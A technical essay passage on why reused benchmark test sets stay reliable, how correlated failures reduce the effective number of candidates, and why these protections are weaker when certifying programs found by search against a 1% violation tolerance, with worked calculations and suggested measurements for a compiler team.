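The good record of reused test sets contradicts only the most pessimistic bounds, in which the error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Errors that large occur only when a search exploits the noise in the scores very effectively.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) applied the ordinary union bound to ImageNet's 50,000 test images. They found that, with 95% probability, the measured accuracies of 257,397 typical models would all be within one percentage point of their true accuracies. Large test sets alone therefore explain much of the stability, provided that the search does not adapt too closely to the scores.

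Reused test sets also mislead less when models make similar errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Accounting for this similarity raised the number of models the test set could support about fourfold. Under a stronger assumption about which images all models get right, the number rose to about 100 million. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models also often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

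Another explanation is that researchers use only part of the feedback. They tend to build on models that beat the previous best and ignore the rest, as the Ladder does by design. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 Kaggle submissions through the Ladder, the rankings were very close to Kaggle's. Bertran and colleagues gave agents only one bit per attempt, indicating whether the attempt beat the best so far, and these agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. They also compressed each agent's final strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent with no access to the validation data could largely reproduce the result from that prompt, so the strategy had not depended on many details of those data.

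Finally, most models evaluated on a benchmark are competent. Recht and colleagues note that researchers discard models that do badly in training, so a poor model is less likely to be selected by luck. They found little evidence to prefer any one explanation. The later failures occurred mostly where data were scarce, which suggests that test size matters a great deal.

### How overlap reduces the effective number of candidates

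The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would give the same familywise risk. It usually lies between 1, when the candidates' results overlap completely, and K, when they are independent.

Suppose 100 bad candidates each have a violation rate of 1%, or very slightly more. Following Mania and colleagues, assume that most inputs are easy and no candidate fails on them. The other 2% are hard, and each candidate fails on a hard input with probability one half, independently of the others. Any two candidates then both fail on one third of the inputs on which at least one of them fails. The effective number follows in four steps:

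1. A set of 299 tests contains about six hard inputs on average. If it contains h, one candidate passes with probability 2^(−h).
2. At least one of the 100 passes with probability 1 − (1 − 2^(−h))^100. This is 96% for five hard inputs and 32% for eight.
3. Averaging over the possible values of h gives a familywise risk of 69.5%.
4. For independent candidates, 1 − (1 − 0.0495)^K equals 0.695 when K is about 23.

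The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of overlap.

| Overlap between two candidates | Risk after 299 tests | Effective number after 299 tests | Tests for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 99.4% | 100 | 754 |
| 33% | 69.5% | 23 | about 710 |
| 82% | 30.4% | 7 | about 550 |
| 100% | 5.0% | 1 | 299 |

Overlap of one third cuts the effective number of candidates from 100 to 23 but reduces the number of tests needed by only about 44. One reason is that the number of tests depends on the logarithm of K. The other is that the effective number rises as the operator adds tests, because candidates pass by luck less often and two are less likely to do so together. After 710 tests, the same 100 candidates are equivalent to about 64 independent ones. An effective number measured on a short test therefore understates the risk on a longer one.

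### How program search differs

The conditions that protected benchmarks are often weaker in a search over programs:

| | Reused benchmarks | Program search |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of candidates | High in the models studied | Often high, but unknown for programs that passed |
| Share of good candidates | Most are competent | Can be 1% or less on a hard specification |
| Number of tests | Often 10,000 or more | Sometimes 5, 40 or a few hundred |
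| Target | A higher score than other models | Few or no violations |

For a compiler, the similarity that matters between programs is how often they fail on the same inputs. Overall agreement can overstate this overlap when failures are rare. Two programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, and never on the same one, still have the same pass-or-fail result on 98% of inputs. Yang and Chen found a related problem in a family of language models. The correlation between the models' results was 0.90 when they pooled all questions, but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking, because a small mathematics test contributed most of the random variation in that score.

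How much harm a wrong choice does depends on the share of good candidates. If the second-best image classifier ranks first by luck, users lose very little. If almost every program in the pool is above the tolerance, a program that ranks first by luck is probably one that the operator should not ship.

The number of tests and the closeness of the target to zero both affect how easily a candidate can look better than it is by luck. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95%, tested on 10,000 images, has to beat its expected score by 4.6 standard deviations to appear one point better than it is, which happens about once in a million trials. A program with a violation rate of 1% averages three violations in 299 tests, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A perfect record is only 1.7 standard deviations better than that average and happens about once in 20 trials. A search over 100 candidates is therefore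 far more likely to find a lucky perfect record than a lucky one-point gain in accuracy.

### Why a stable ranking does not support a 1% claim

A certificate compares one artifact with a fixed limit, so it can be wrong even when the ranking of models holds. The best CIFAR-10 model in the study by Recht and colleagues kept its first place on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A certificate for a 2% tolerance would have looked justified on the old test set and been wrong on the new one. Harder images probably caused most of this increase, so even a search that corrected perfectly for K could have issued that certificate.

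Score inflation that is harmless on a leaderboard can also be as large as a program's entire error tolerance. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, tuning on the test set raised every model's score on the paraphrase task by 1 to 1.6 points and barely changed their ranking. The models were right about 80% to 87% of the time, so the extra point hardly mattered. But for a program that must fail on at most 1% of inputs, one point is the difference between a perfect program and one at the limit.

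### What a compiler team could measure

A team can check how closely its own search resembles the benchmark case by measuring how much its candidates' failures overlap. To do this, it needs to keep running some rejected candidates after their first violation and record every search input on which they fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures overlap by dividing the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. A compiler team should count every input on which both programs fail, even if their outputs differ, because either failure would have led to rejection. The worked example uses this definition of overlap. The measurement helps forecast the risk but does not justify a smaller K in a certificate, because rejected programs usually fail more often than those near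 the limit, and their failures may overlap differently.

The team can also test accepted artifacts from past searches on fresh inputs. *FML-bench* (2026) tracks the difference between an agent's improvement on validation data and on test data. For programs accepted with no violations in testing, the corresponding gap is the violation rate on fresh inputs. With 3,000 inputs, a program at the 1% limit has about 30 violations and one at 0.1% has about three, so the two are easy to tell apart. If longer searches on similar specifications yield a larger share of bad programs, selection is a likely cause. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes this pattern in research agents that use the same validation data to guide a search and to choose its winner.

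The team can estimate the share of good candidates by running more search tests and counting how many programs still pass. Going from 299 to 598 tests eliminates about 95% of the surviving programs with a violation rate of 1%, but only 26% of those with a rate of 0.1%. If most survivors fail the added tests, the search was mainly finding programs that had passed by luck. The team should repeat this on several test sets, because programs that share a hidden failure can all pass the same tests.
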